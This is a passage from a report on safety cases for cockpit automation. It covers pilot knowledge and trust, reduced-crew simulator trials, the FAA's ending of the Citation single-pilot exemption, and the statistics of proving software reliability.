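| Unawareness | The pilot does not know something, and does not know that they don't | The pilot has never heard of MCAS |

The logic also has rules, or axioms. In words, three of them are:

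- If a pilot knows something, it is true.
- If a pilot believes something, the pilot believes that they know it.
- A pilot takes an action only if they believe it is safe.

Ahrenbach and Goodloe left out negative introspection, a common axiom that people who do not know something know that they don't. They argued that several crews had crashed because they were unaware of what they didn't know.

One of their examples is Air India flight 855, a Boeing 747 that crashed into the sea on 1 January 1978. The captain's attitude indicator falsely showed a bank to the right, so the captain rolled steeply left. The analysis goes as follows:

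1. The left roll would have been safe if all the attitude indicators had shown a steep right bank.
2. Only the captain's did. The statement "all the indicators show a right bank" was false, so the captain could not have known it.
3. The captain rolled left, and so must have believed that this was safe. It follows that the captain believed they knew the statement was true.
4. Nobody can believe that they know something while also knowing that they don't.
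5. The captain therefore did not know the statement, and was unaware of not knowing it.

Alves and colleagues checked the proof with software and found it valid, but they were not convinced by it. Nothing in the formal version connects the indicators to the roll, so the proof would work equally well if the false statement were "today is Christmas Day". They also thought it contrived to leave out an axiom and then blame accidents on its absence. But adding the axiom would make things worse, because pilots could then never be wrong about anything. Under the second rule, anyone who believes something also believes that they know it, and under the axiom, anyone who believes that they know something really does know it.

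Their own explanation is simpler. The captain held a false belief and acted on it. The choice of explanation affects which remedy to design. A cue that prompts pilots to question what they know might address unawareness, while a computer could address a false belief by comparing all the attitude sources and rejecting the faulty one, or by challenging the roll. The second remedy seems more dependable because it does not require pilots to doubt themselves in an emergency. The logic also groups accidents that were quite different. In two of Ahrenbach and Goodloe's other examples, Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperu flight 603, the crews knew that their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them.

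*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018) extended the logic by attaching to each action the conditions under which it is safe. This partly supplies the missing connection. It also suggests that a computer could detect a pilot's unsafe input during flight, work out which fact the pilot must be missing, and display it.

In a different approach, Alves and colleagues described the aircraft as a set of states and stored the pilot's beliefs separately, so that a belief could be out of date. They then used a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events, to look for a path to a stall. It found a four-step path, loosely based on Air France 447, in which the pilot pulls back on the stick believing that stall protection is still on. The researchers had written that reaction into the model, so the result shows that the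 search works, but not how often real pilots would react that way. They call both approaches very preliminary.

Designers can use related methods to look for problems earlier. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* combines model checking with simulated pilots, and uses an incident in which an Airbus speed protection surprised the crew of Tarom flight 381. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, describes a NASA-funded project that checks whether a pilot and an automated copilot stay safe together when the pilot responds late. Designers could have used a check like that to examine what MCAS would do to the aircraft if the pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of four. None of these methods can supply the real distribution of response times, which has to come from trials.

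### Trust that is too high or too low

Pilots who know how a system works can still misjudge how reliable it is. If they trust it too much, they may stop checking it, as happened on Asiana Flight 214. If they trust it too little, they may ignore correct warnings, switch off useful protections or take over when the automation is doing better than they would.

Pilots' reports of how much they trust a system are weak evidence, because pilots may act differently from what they say. A simulator trial can measure how often they correct the automation's mistakes and how often they override it when it is right. Suppose the automation makes five mistakes in 100 decisions. Pilot A accepts all 100 decisions, while Pilot B corrects four of the mistakes but also overrides 19 of the 95 correct decisions.

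| | Uncorrected mistakes | Unnecessary overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 5 | 0 |
| Pilot B | 1 | 19 |

If an uncorrected mistake does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary override, pilot B is safer, with 29 units of harm against 50. But this depends on how often the automation is wrong. If it makes only one mistake in 10,000 decisions and pilot B behaves the same way, pilot B prevents 0.8 mistakes on average and makes about 2,000 unnecessary overrides. Pilot B is then safer only if a mistake does at least 2,500 times as much harm as an override. So a trial with frequent failures can make suspicious pilots look safer than they would be in service. It may also make pilots more suspicious than usual.

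One way to keep trust at the right level is to show pilots what the automation is about to do. *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that carries out the checklist for overheated engine oil after one pilot is incapacitated. The display shows each action with a countdown, so the remaining pilot can stop it. The pilots who advised on the design thought switching off an engine was too important to leave to the system alone. In the trial, pilots disliked spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask other sounds. Only four pilots took part, so the results are more useful for improving the design than for showing that pilots would trust it appropriately.

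The name "intelligent assistant" is disputed. The FAA advises against words such as "assistant" and "teaming" because they can mislead pilots about what the system can do, but Saunders and colleagues cite European work that predicts future systems will act as "cognitive teammates". The FAA's caution makes sense for a safety case, because a human colleague who handles one emergency well will probably cope with a similar one, while automation may not. Researchers could test the name's effect by giving two groups of pilots the same system under different names and comparing how often they check it.

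### Training pilots or simplifying the system

A more basic objection to claim 3 is that no training can make pilots fully understand a complex system. Even Airbus's engineers missed the gap in the filter on Qantas flight 72, so pilots, with much less time and information, could not have been expected to find it. Rosenkrans quotes David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, telling a safety forum that automation puts "a layer of apparent simplicity" over a growing number of connected parts. The system seems simple until a failure spreads from one part to the next.

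A common view is that designers should reduce what pilots have to know. The FAA recommends fewer modes, settings and combinations. Removing even a few modes can eliminate many combinations. An autopilot with six modes for pitch, four for roll and four for thrust has up to 96 combinations, and removing two pitch modes and one thrust mode cuts that to 48. Removing exceptions to how the automation normally behaves may help even more. If the 777's autothrottle had protected against low speed in every mode, the pilots of Asiana 214 would not have needed to know what "hold" meant for their airspeed. The redesign of MCAS similarly removed the need for pilots to recognize that it would keep acting on one false reading.

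Another approach is to give pilots a single measure that covers many possible failures. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, propose showing how much of the actuators' capacity remains:

remaining capacity = 1 − (current control input ÷ maximum control input)

If the autopilot is using 8 of the 10 degrees available on a control surface, a 20% margin remains. A pilot can see that the margin is shrinking without knowing whether the cause is ice, damage or a weak actuator. Researchers tried two arrangements in a simulator. In the first, the pilot watched the margin and took over when it got low. In the second, the autopilot kept flying, and the pilot estimated two of its control settings for it. Both kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and preserved more of the margin, but the participants were one airline pilot and several university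 students. The second arrangement also requires pilots to understand the failure well enough to estimate the settings.

Simplifying the controls can also hide complexity without removing it. The FAA warns against this and asks that the system's behaviour stay predictable to the pilot. A single "fly safely" button would be easy to learn, but if it did different things after different failures, it would not help pilots predict what the aircraft would do. The manufacturer should test a simplified system after failures as well as in normal flight, by asking pilots what the aircraft will do next and comparing their answers with what happens.

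Claim 3 requires pilots to predict the aircraft's behaviour well enough to act in time, and to have a safe response when they cannot explain what it is doing. It does not require them to understand everything, which the objection rightly says is impossible. Training still matters for the safe response. Woods wanted pilots to practise more unusual situations in which one failure leads to another. Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, told the same forum that pilots should also fly manually what the automation normally flies, so that the aircraft feels familiar when the automation disengages.

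A manufacturer that simplifies a system may also want to shorten the training, but the FAA notes that there is no current method for deciding which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need. Until there is one, a safety case for training that omits a topic should include trials of how pilots who never learned it handle the failures in which they would have used it.

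## What it means to be as safe as a competent pilot

Claim 4 is that the automation flies at least as safely as a competent pilot in the same conditions. The claim is needed because a pilot can understand an autopilot perfectly and still be worse off with it if it flies badly. "Competent" normally means qualified and current: the pilot holds the right licence for the aircraft, and has recently flown it and passed a check. The manufacturer still has several choices to make within that definition, and some make the claim far easier to support than others.

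### Which pilot, and doing what

| Choice | Easier to match | Harder to match |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A newly licensed pilot | An experienced airline captain |
| Crew | One pilot | Two pilots who check each other |
| Health | Pilots as they are, including tired and sick ones | Pilots who are rested and well |
| Equipment | Basic instruments | Today's autopilots and warning systems |
| Task | Holding altitude in cruise | Choosing where to land after a failure |
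| Conditions | Clear weather and a healthy aircraft | Storms, or several failures at once |

An autopilot can be safer than the average pilot and still be less safe than most pilots. Suppose nine pilots out of ten have one serious accident per 10 million flight hours, and the tenth has ten. The average is then 1.9. An autopilot with a rate of 1.5 beats that average but is worse than nine pilots out of ten. Installing it everywhere would cut accidents by about a fifth, but installing it only at an airline that employs no weak pilots would raise that airline's accidents by half.

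The kind of flying matters even more. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of workshop slides on new types of aircraft such as air taxis, gives 1.54 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for personal flying in small aircraft and 0.034 for corporate flying, which usually has paid crews. The first rate is 45 times the second. Pilots account for only part of that gap, because the aircraft, airports and weather differ too. But a developer who used the personal flying rate as a benchmark for a business jet would be setting a very low standard.

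The fairest baseline is whoever would otherwise do the task. For an airliner, that is two qualified pilots with today's equipment, and for many private aircraft it is one pilot. A testable version of claim 4 might be that, after any single hydraulic failure in cruise, the automation completes the checklist and lands at a suitable airport at least as reliably as two-pilot crews do in the same simulator scenarios. A manufacturer would need many claims like this, and gaps between them would show the tasks on which nobody had compared the automation with pilots.

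Healthy pilots are the right baseline for comparing skill, but that comparison does not account for one advantage of automation, which does not fall asleep or have a heart attack. So a safety case should also compare whole operations, including flights on which a pilot becomes unfit or the automation fails.

A human benchmark also conflicts with how engineers set targets for equipment. Accident rates cover pilot error, weather and maintenance, while the target of one in a billion per flight hour covers one catastrophic failure condition in the aircraft's systems. NASA warns against equating the two kinds of target. But when software takes over a pilot's decisions, a bad decision that investigators would have called pilot error becomes a system failure. If pilots' bad decisions cause one fatal accident per 10 million hours, software that matches them causes 100 times as many such accidents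 as the target allows. Alves and colleagues avoid this conflict by applying the human benchmark only to the more autonomous functions.

### Better on average and worse in an emergency

Automation can perform better than pilots overall but much worse when something unusual happens. In this made-up example, pilots and automation each fly 100 million flights, and 1,000 of those flights involve a rare emergency.

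| | Pilots | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents on ordinary flights | 50 | 10 |
| Accidents in the 1,000 emergencies | 10 | 40 |
| Total accidents | 60 | 50 |

The automation prevents ten accidents overall, but people on a flight with an emergency are four times as likely to have an accident as they would be with the pilots. The overall advantage also depends on how common emergencies are. With 2,000 emergencies instead of 1,000, the pilots would have 70 accidents and the automation 90. Estimates of how often rare emergencies happen are rough, so an advantage that depends on them may not hold in practice.

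A rule that automation must match pilots in every condition would reject this system, resulting in ten more accidents. A rule based only on total accidents would approve it, even though its designers had left a known weakness. A better rule would require fewer accidents in total, even under pessimistic assumptions about emergencies, and limit how much worse the automation may be in any one kind of emergency. If a pilot is still on board, the designer may be able to keep both advantages by leaving those emergencies to the pilot, provided that claim 3 holds and there is time for a handover. Without a pilot on board, the "never give up" functions that Alves and colleagues propose would have to handle them.

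### York's two ways of validating a controller

Alexander and colleagues describe two ways to validate an adaptive controller. One compares it side by side with a conventional controller, and the other directly proves adequate handling. For each, they set three goals, which correspond to their three regions of flight.

| Region of flight with the conventional controller | Side-by-side comparison | Direct proof |
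|---|---|---|
| Normal | The two controllers behave alike | The aircraft handles conventionally |
| Abnormal but safe | They still behave alike | Handling is acceptable, perhaps no worse than after a "major" failure |
| Unsafe | The conventional controller is no guide, so engineers simulate damage that the new one should survive | Handling is acceptable, perhaps no worse than after a "hazardous" failure |

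A side-by-side comparison is easy to judge, because any large difference needs an explanation. But it can miss mistakes that the new controller shares with the old one. For example, a new design that matched the original A330 filter could have had the same flaw that led to injuries on Qantas flight 72. Direct proof avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what "adequate" means. Test pilots often use the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how hard an aircraft is to control, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The scale suits a controller that a person steers through, but it is of little use when the automation makes all the inputs.

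Both methods were meant for comparing controllers and need changes before they can support a comparison with pilots. Two good pilots may move the stick quite differently on the same approach, so matching one pilot's movements would prove very little. Researchers should instead compare results, such as the speed margin, the touchdown point and the time taken to respond to a fault. Direct proof could use the standards that pilots have to meet. For example, candidates for a US airline transport licence must stay within 100 feet of their altitude in a steep turn. Meeting such standards would show that the automation can pass the test, but not that it is as safe as the pilots who pass it.

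Alexander and colleagues add that their outline assumes testing and simulation will be enough to validate an adaptive controller, and that this assumption may be wrong. It is more doubtful when the controller is being compared with pilots, because much of a pilot's value comes from handling situations that nobody thought to simulate.

### The licensing approach

Regulators license pilots without being able to check in advance every decision they will make. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a dissertation by a US naval officer, examines whether automation could be approved in a similar way. The Navy clears an aircraft through engineering analysis that assumes a qualified pilot will fly it, but it qualifies the pilot largely through trust. To become a helicopter aircraft commander, a pilot completes a syllabus and faces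 an oral board, and a commanding officer then decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement in abnormal conditions.

Costello applied the idea to landing a helicopter in a confined area:

1. Break the steps that a qualified pilot takes into basic requirements. For example, the wind and the elevation of the landing site must be within limits.
2. Write a specification of when the system may act on its own, and check its logic with theorem-proving software.
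3. Turn the specification into a protocol of eight yes-or-no assessments, which gives 256 possible combinations of answers.
4. Flight-test the system, first in controlled conditions and then in more realistic ones.

The system that Costello examined could do the task under controlled conditions but could not complete it in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This shows a weakness in the first step, because a list of what pilots do can leave out how they would respond to the unexpected. The result covers one task and one system from several years ago, so it does not show what newer systems can do.

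Costello also used 729 simulations, with different combinations of error in a radar and an infrared sensor, to measure how much sensor error leaves a system with information about its surroundings that is too poor for sound decisions. A licence for automation could then set a maximum sensor error beyond which the system may not decide for itself, a condition that no pilot's licence needs.

A licence test for software would have to cover much more than one for pilots, because software that handles one emergency well may still fail in a similar one. Pilots also gain responsibility in stages, from student to captain, and NASA proposes similar stages for automation. The software would first give advice, then assist the pilot, and become responsible for safety only after it had proved itself in real operations. Licensing software in stages seems better than relying on a single examination, although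 how many hours each stage should last is a separate problem.

### The accidents that pilots prevent

Studies have linked human error to as many as 80% of accidents, but accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show that replacing pilots would improve safety. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) point out that Uber used the role of human error in accidents to argue that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible.

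The study compares this with a problem from the Second World War. The Allies had mapped the bullet holes in returning bombers and at first planned to put armour where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that they should protect the areas without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Airliner data have the opposite gap, since they leave out successes rather than losses.

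In a presentation the same year, Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, estimated how many successes are missing:

1. Jet airliners made about 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, and had 388 accidents.
2. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310.
3. Pilots step in to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Over the same period, that comes to about 48.8 million flights that ended without an accident.

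This is only a thought experiment, as Holbrook says. The 20% comes from PARC/CAST, the FAA and industry working group whose 2013 study also covered mode confusion, and not from a NASA measurement. The group probably based the figure on its data from trained observers on 9,155 flights, and the calculation extends it to every jet flight in the world for ten years. The 80% is the top of a range that includes military accidents. Above all, many malfunctions are minor, and the estimate does not measure how many would have led to an accident if the pilots had done nothing.

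Still, the conclusion holds even if the numbers are far off. Pilots prevented more accidents than they contributed to if even one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident. If the true share was one in 10,000, they prevented about 4,900 accidents. But this comparison assumes that nothing else would have handled the malfunctions. A new autopilot would also handle many of them, so claim 4 depends on how many it would handle worse than pilots do.

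Some of what pilots do is not in any manual. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, only 12.4% of which fully kept to the published path and altitudes. The reasons for the deviations are unknown, but may often have been weather or traffic. Even so, an automated pilot that always followed the published procedure would behave differently from most flights.

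The NASA team also looked for evidence of prevention in flight recorder data. They trained a program to recognize warning signs by comparing flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet before landing with flights that were not. They then searched the uneventful flights for moments when the signs appeared and went away. On one flight, the risk dropped sharply after the crew selected a lower speed. Recorders cannot show why a pilot acted, so the team recommends combining such data with interviews. Airlines collect little of this information. Air traffic controllers in the study were reluctant to report their good decisions because they saw them as just part of the job.

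A manufacturer could use the same method to list preventive actions and test whether the automation takes them or makes them unnecessary. Without such a list, a comparison based on accidents will include the human mistakes that the automation removes but omit the accidents that pilots prevent.

### Simulator trials with fewer pilots

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a NASA and FAA trial that measured what happens when a pilot is missing. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, with and without failures. In some runs both pilots were on duty, in others one was resting and had to be called back, and in others one pilot flew alone.

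In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report the results for one of the six failures, a leak that disabled one hydraulic system and disconnected the autopilot shortly before descent. Six crews flew each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average time to start the right checklist |
|---|---|
| Two pilots on duty | 0.9 minutes |
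| One on duty and one resting | About 3 minutes |
| One pilot alone | About 3 minutes |

The delay with a resting pilot was largely built into the experiment, because the researchers did not let that pilot return until two minutes after the alert. Pilots flying alone had a real delay, because they had to fly by hand while they found the handbook and the right page. Once they started the checklist, they did not take significantly longer to finish it, although with so few crews the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

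Two of the lone pilots also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One meant to hold altitude but chose a different mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other was working through the checklist when the automation reduced thrust and began a descent that air traffic control had already approved. The aircraft descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before the pilot engaged the second autopilot, which had been available throughout. In another run, a captain returned from rest and the first officer did not point out where to begin the checklist. The crew missed two items, including switching off the hydraulic pumps, which could have overheated and started a fire.

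Everyone landed safely in all the scenarios, but this is the weakest evidence because six landings are too few to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. Pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, and rated both reduced-crew arrangements as generally unacceptable after a failure. According to Werfelman, workload after failures was significantly higher for pilots flying alone. The ratings may partly reflect pilots' dislike of the idea, but the altitude losses and missed items do not depend on opinion.

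The researchers used an ordinary cockpit with no new technology, so the trial does not show that a well-designed single-pilot aircraft would be unsafe. It is more useful for identifying what the second pilot contributes. Automation that replaced that pilot would have to keep the aircraft on its path during the checklist, find the right procedure within about a minute, flag a wrong mode and detect if the remaining pilot became ill. The researchers called existing automation "strong, silent and yet brittle" and did not think that more automation of that kind would be enough.

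Europe's regulator, EASA, reached a similar conclusion. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, it commissioned a study in 2021 of single-pilot flights and of "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 EASA reported that, with current cockpit designs, the study could not sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations were as safe as today's two-pilot flights. The problems included pilot incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking and the loss of one pilot checking the other. Flying the whole trip with one pilot would be even harder to justify. A safety case has to show that the operations are as safe as current flights, and a lack of evidence that they are dangerous is not enough.

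### Autoland and Merlin

Garmin's emergency Autoland, for light aircraft, has to meet a much lower standard, because the alternative is usually a passenger who cannot fly. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio and lands. Suppose such a passenger would survive one time in ten without the system, and the system lands safely nine times in ten. It would then save eight more lives in every ten such emergencies with one passenger on board, although it would be far too dangerous as a replacement for a healthy pilot.

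Autoland's first emergency use, on 20 December 2025, did not fit this comparison neatly. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They were not incapacitated but chose to leave it in control, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The choice was sensible because lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices.

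The landing is good evidence that the system works outside tests, but not that Autoland flies better than an able pilot, because nobody knows how the crew would have done without it. The landing also suggests that people will use emergency automation when the pilot is somewhere between full health and collapse. The safety case should cover those situations too, including what happens if an able pilot takes over partway through the descent.

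New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority is reviewing a system being developed by Merlin, an American company, that is meant to take over tasks pilots now perform on ordinary flights. Merlin has to compare each function with a competent pilot doing the same job, because an incapacitated pilot would be the wrong baseline for such a system. If an operator later uses the system to remove a pilot from a two-pilot aircraft, the baseline becomes the full crew, even if the software has not changed.

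### The Citation 500 exemption

In September 2026, the FAA ended a policy that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation 500 series business jets that normally require two (*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions*, 2026). Some versions of the jet were certified under Part 23, the rules for smaller aircraft, and one pilot may fly them if they carry certain extra equipment. Others were certified under the stricter Part 25 rules and need two pilots. Since 1984, exemptions had allowed suitably trained pilots to fly the Part 25 versions alone.

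When it granted the first exemption, the FAA reasoned that no data showed single-pilot flights in the Part 23 versions to be less safe than two-pilot flights in the others. That is a weak argument, since missing data cannot show that two things are equal. The agency has now given three reasons for changing its mind:

- **Many exemption holders broke the conditions.** A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device and falsified checks. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or could not extend it.
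- **The accident rate was higher.** Over 18 years, Part 25 Citations with one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 Citations with one pilot.
- **Nobody was supervising the pilots.** The exemptions belonged to training providers, which had no further involvement once a pilot had qualified. A pilot might not even learn that the exemption had ended.

Both groups flew with one pilot, so the accident figure does not measure the value of a second. The difference between the groups could come from the aircraft, the training or the kinds of trip. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per flight hour. If the exempt aircraft flew twice as many hours each, the two groups would have the same accident rate per hour, and if they flew fewer hours, the gap per hour would be larger than the gap per aircraft.

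A few weeks later, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford made a different comparison. In AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), he cites NTSB data showing that the accident record under the exemption was more than twice that of two-pilot operations. This is closer to the comparison that matters, but the notice does not include it. Even if the figure is right, poor training could explain part of the difference. According to the FAA, the pilot in a May 2025 crash that killed all six people on board had received an improper check six months earlier, although investigators have yet to determine the cause. A pilot without a valid check does not meet the definition of a competent pilot, so these accidents are much better evidence about the exemption as people used it than about what one competent pilot can do.

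That was still a good reason to end it, because the law requires an exemption to provide an equivalent level of safety or cause no adverse effect on it, and the conditions meant to ensure this had failed. Pilots and operators dispute how the FAA ended it. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' group, wanted the agency to release its data. They then asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group (Ryan, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*, 2026). The NBAA has suggested allowing single-pilot flights with extra training and an approved modification to the aircraft. Bedford told the association that the idea was interesting and talks could continue. The proposal would at least tie the permission to a particular aircraft and its equipment, which is easier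 to supervise than a note in a pilot's logbook.

### Manufacturers, unions and regulators

Most large aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working towards single-pilot aircraft, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. Part of the attraction is that airlines would pay and train fewer pilots. Supporters also argue that machines will eventually do the work at least as well as people, and that letting one pilot rest in cruise could reduce fatigue. Some pilots in the NASA trial agreed about fatigue, provided the resting pilot could return quickly.

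The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America, opposes any reduction below two pilots. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) argues that having two pilots on the flight deck is key to safety and security. The union has an interest in keeping the jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling the aircraft. Its strongest point does not depend on that interest. Two-pilot crews achieved the safety record it defends, and no other arrangement has a comparable record. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) also takes up NASA's argument about the everyday problems that pilots solve without anyone recording them.

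Safety specialists may be starting to agree with the union. In *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, Dubois writes that Airbus is making progress with the technology, but the case for keeping at least two people in the cockpit is gaining support. Regulators have not permanently ruled out smaller crews. EASA's objection is about what can be demonstrated with current cockpits, and the FAA is still discussing the Citations, so a manufacturer could reopen the question with better equipment.

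Much of the disagreement is about whether the automation assists the two pilots or replaces one of them. An automatic system that catches a wrong mode setting could make a two-pilot flight safer, and ALPA would have little reason to object. If an airline then used that system to justify removing a pilot, the manufacturer would have to show that the system caught at least as much as the second pilot did, including problems that the pilot handled and nobody recorded.

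## How much evidence the comparison needs

To support claim 4, a manufacturer has to show that the automation fails no more often than a competent pilot. The most direct way is to fly the system and count its failures. But catastrophic failures, which matter most, are so rare that this would take impractically long, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

### The failure-free-hours rule

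Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it flies for a given time without failing is then:

probability of no failure = e^(−rate × hours)

Here e is about 2.718. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a limit, an engineer needs a test so long that a system exactly at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, the rate multiplied by the hours has to equal about three:

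failure-free hours needed ≈ 3 ÷ limit on the failure rate

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours a year, which gives these figures:

| Limit per flight hour | Hours with no failures | Fleet time | Hours if there is one failure | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years | 47 million | 16 years |
| One in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years | 4.7 billion | About 1,600 years |

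A single failure therefore increases the required flying by more than half, assuming the engineers leave the system unchanged. If they fix the fault, the system is different, and a cautious assessor starts counting the flying again from zero.

Good systems often fail the test too. A system three times safer than the limit has only a 37% chance of completing it without a failure, and one ten times safer has a 74% chance.

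The rule applies to landings or emergencies as well as to hours. To show that automation mishandles fewer than one hydraulic failure in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 simulated failures with no mistakes. Computers can run that many simulations, which is more than human crews can fly. NASA's reduced-crew trial had six safe landings in each arrangement. By an exact version of the same calculation, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

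### The two 1993 papers on software

Two 1993 papers examined what this means for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control program that reads its inputs ten times a second and may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That allows about one wrong output in 360 trillion. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

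Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this with data from an experiment in which researchers had removed six bugs from a program. On that trend, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was good enough, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures. If engineers concluded from this that the versions failed independently, they would calculate a failure rate for the combined system more than 300 times too low.

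Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record predicts. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the program, the answer is:

chance of surviving the next period = hours already survived ÷ (hours already survived + hours still to come)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

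Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on proving it by experiment. Some engineers have since cited such arguments to defend approving software without assigning it a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They think a calculation should reveal when confidence is limited. For a safety case they are surely right, because whoever accepts the risk needs to know how much doubt there is.

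### Comparing two rates

The failure-free-hours rule tests one rate against a fixed number. A comparison with pilots needs more data, because chance affects both accident counts and the difference between them may be small.

Accident counts vary by chance, typically by roughly their square root. If pilots have 100 accidents and the automation has 80 in the same number of hours, the difference is 20, but chance typically shifts it by about 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% improvement with 95% confidence, researchers need enough flying for about 280 accidents among pilots and 220 with the automation. If pilots have one accident per 10 million hours, that means 2.8 billion hours each for pilots and the automation. The fleet in the earlier example would need more than 900 years to fly that many hours, compared with ten years to test the single rate.

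Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, reached a similar result for self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) summarizes their single-rate test. Matching the US average of about one death per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing a rate 20% below the human one would take 225 years. (The article converts this to 500 billion miles, but 100 cars would cover only about 5 billion in that time.)

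A large safety advantage is much easier to show. If the pilots' accident rate is well known and the automation has had no accidents, the comparison reduces to the single-rate test. But benchmarks from small groups are uncertain too. If the chosen pilots had ten accidents in 100 million hours, their true rate could plausibly be little more than half that, and automation that had to beat the lower figure would need almost twice as many failure-free hours. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to choose a benchmark with plenty of data, even if it comes from pilots the automation would not replace.

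### Starting with confidence that the software has no faults

Bayesian reasoning starts with how strongly an assessor believes something and adjusts that belief as evidence arrives. For software, a useful starting belief is that it contains no dangerous faults, because software without them would never fail dangerously, however long it flew. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine this belief with a record of failure-free operation.

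The assessor has to supply only the probability that the software is fault-free. For the case where it does have faults, the method assumes whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction, which is why its developers call it conservative. A small example goes like this:

1. The assessor is 90% confident that the software has no dangerous faults.
2. The system completes 1,000 flights without a failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it completes the next 1,000.
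3. If faulty software failed often, the first 1,000 flights would probably have exposed it. If it failed extremely rarely, the next 1,000 would probably be safe anyway. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 1,400 flights.
4. Software that bad has a 49% chance of surviving 1,000 flights. The clean record therefore raises the assessor's confidence that there are no faults from 90% to about 95%.
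5. The chance of completing the next 1,000 flights is at least 95% + (5% × 49%), or about 97%.

An observer with no earlier beliefs would put that chance at 50%. The advantage shrinks as the prediction extends further ahead:

| Future flights compared with past flights | Worst case, starting at 50% confidence | Worst case, starting at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 83% | 97% |
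| Five times as many | 65% | 94% |
| Ten times as many | 60% | 93% |

The prediction never falls below the starting confidence, so most of the result depends on that number, which is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. But software assessors see few products and rarely learn whether one was fault-free.

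A developer's record of success gives only limited assurance about its next system. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the next system only a 92% chance of success after ten successes out of ten, if the assessor starts with no other knowledge. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether following a standard justifies the confidence placed in it.

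The calculation also assumes that each flight is an independent trial. A thousand landings at one airport in one summer are much less informative than a thousand in varied conditions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work showing that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

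### What if the safety claim is wrong?

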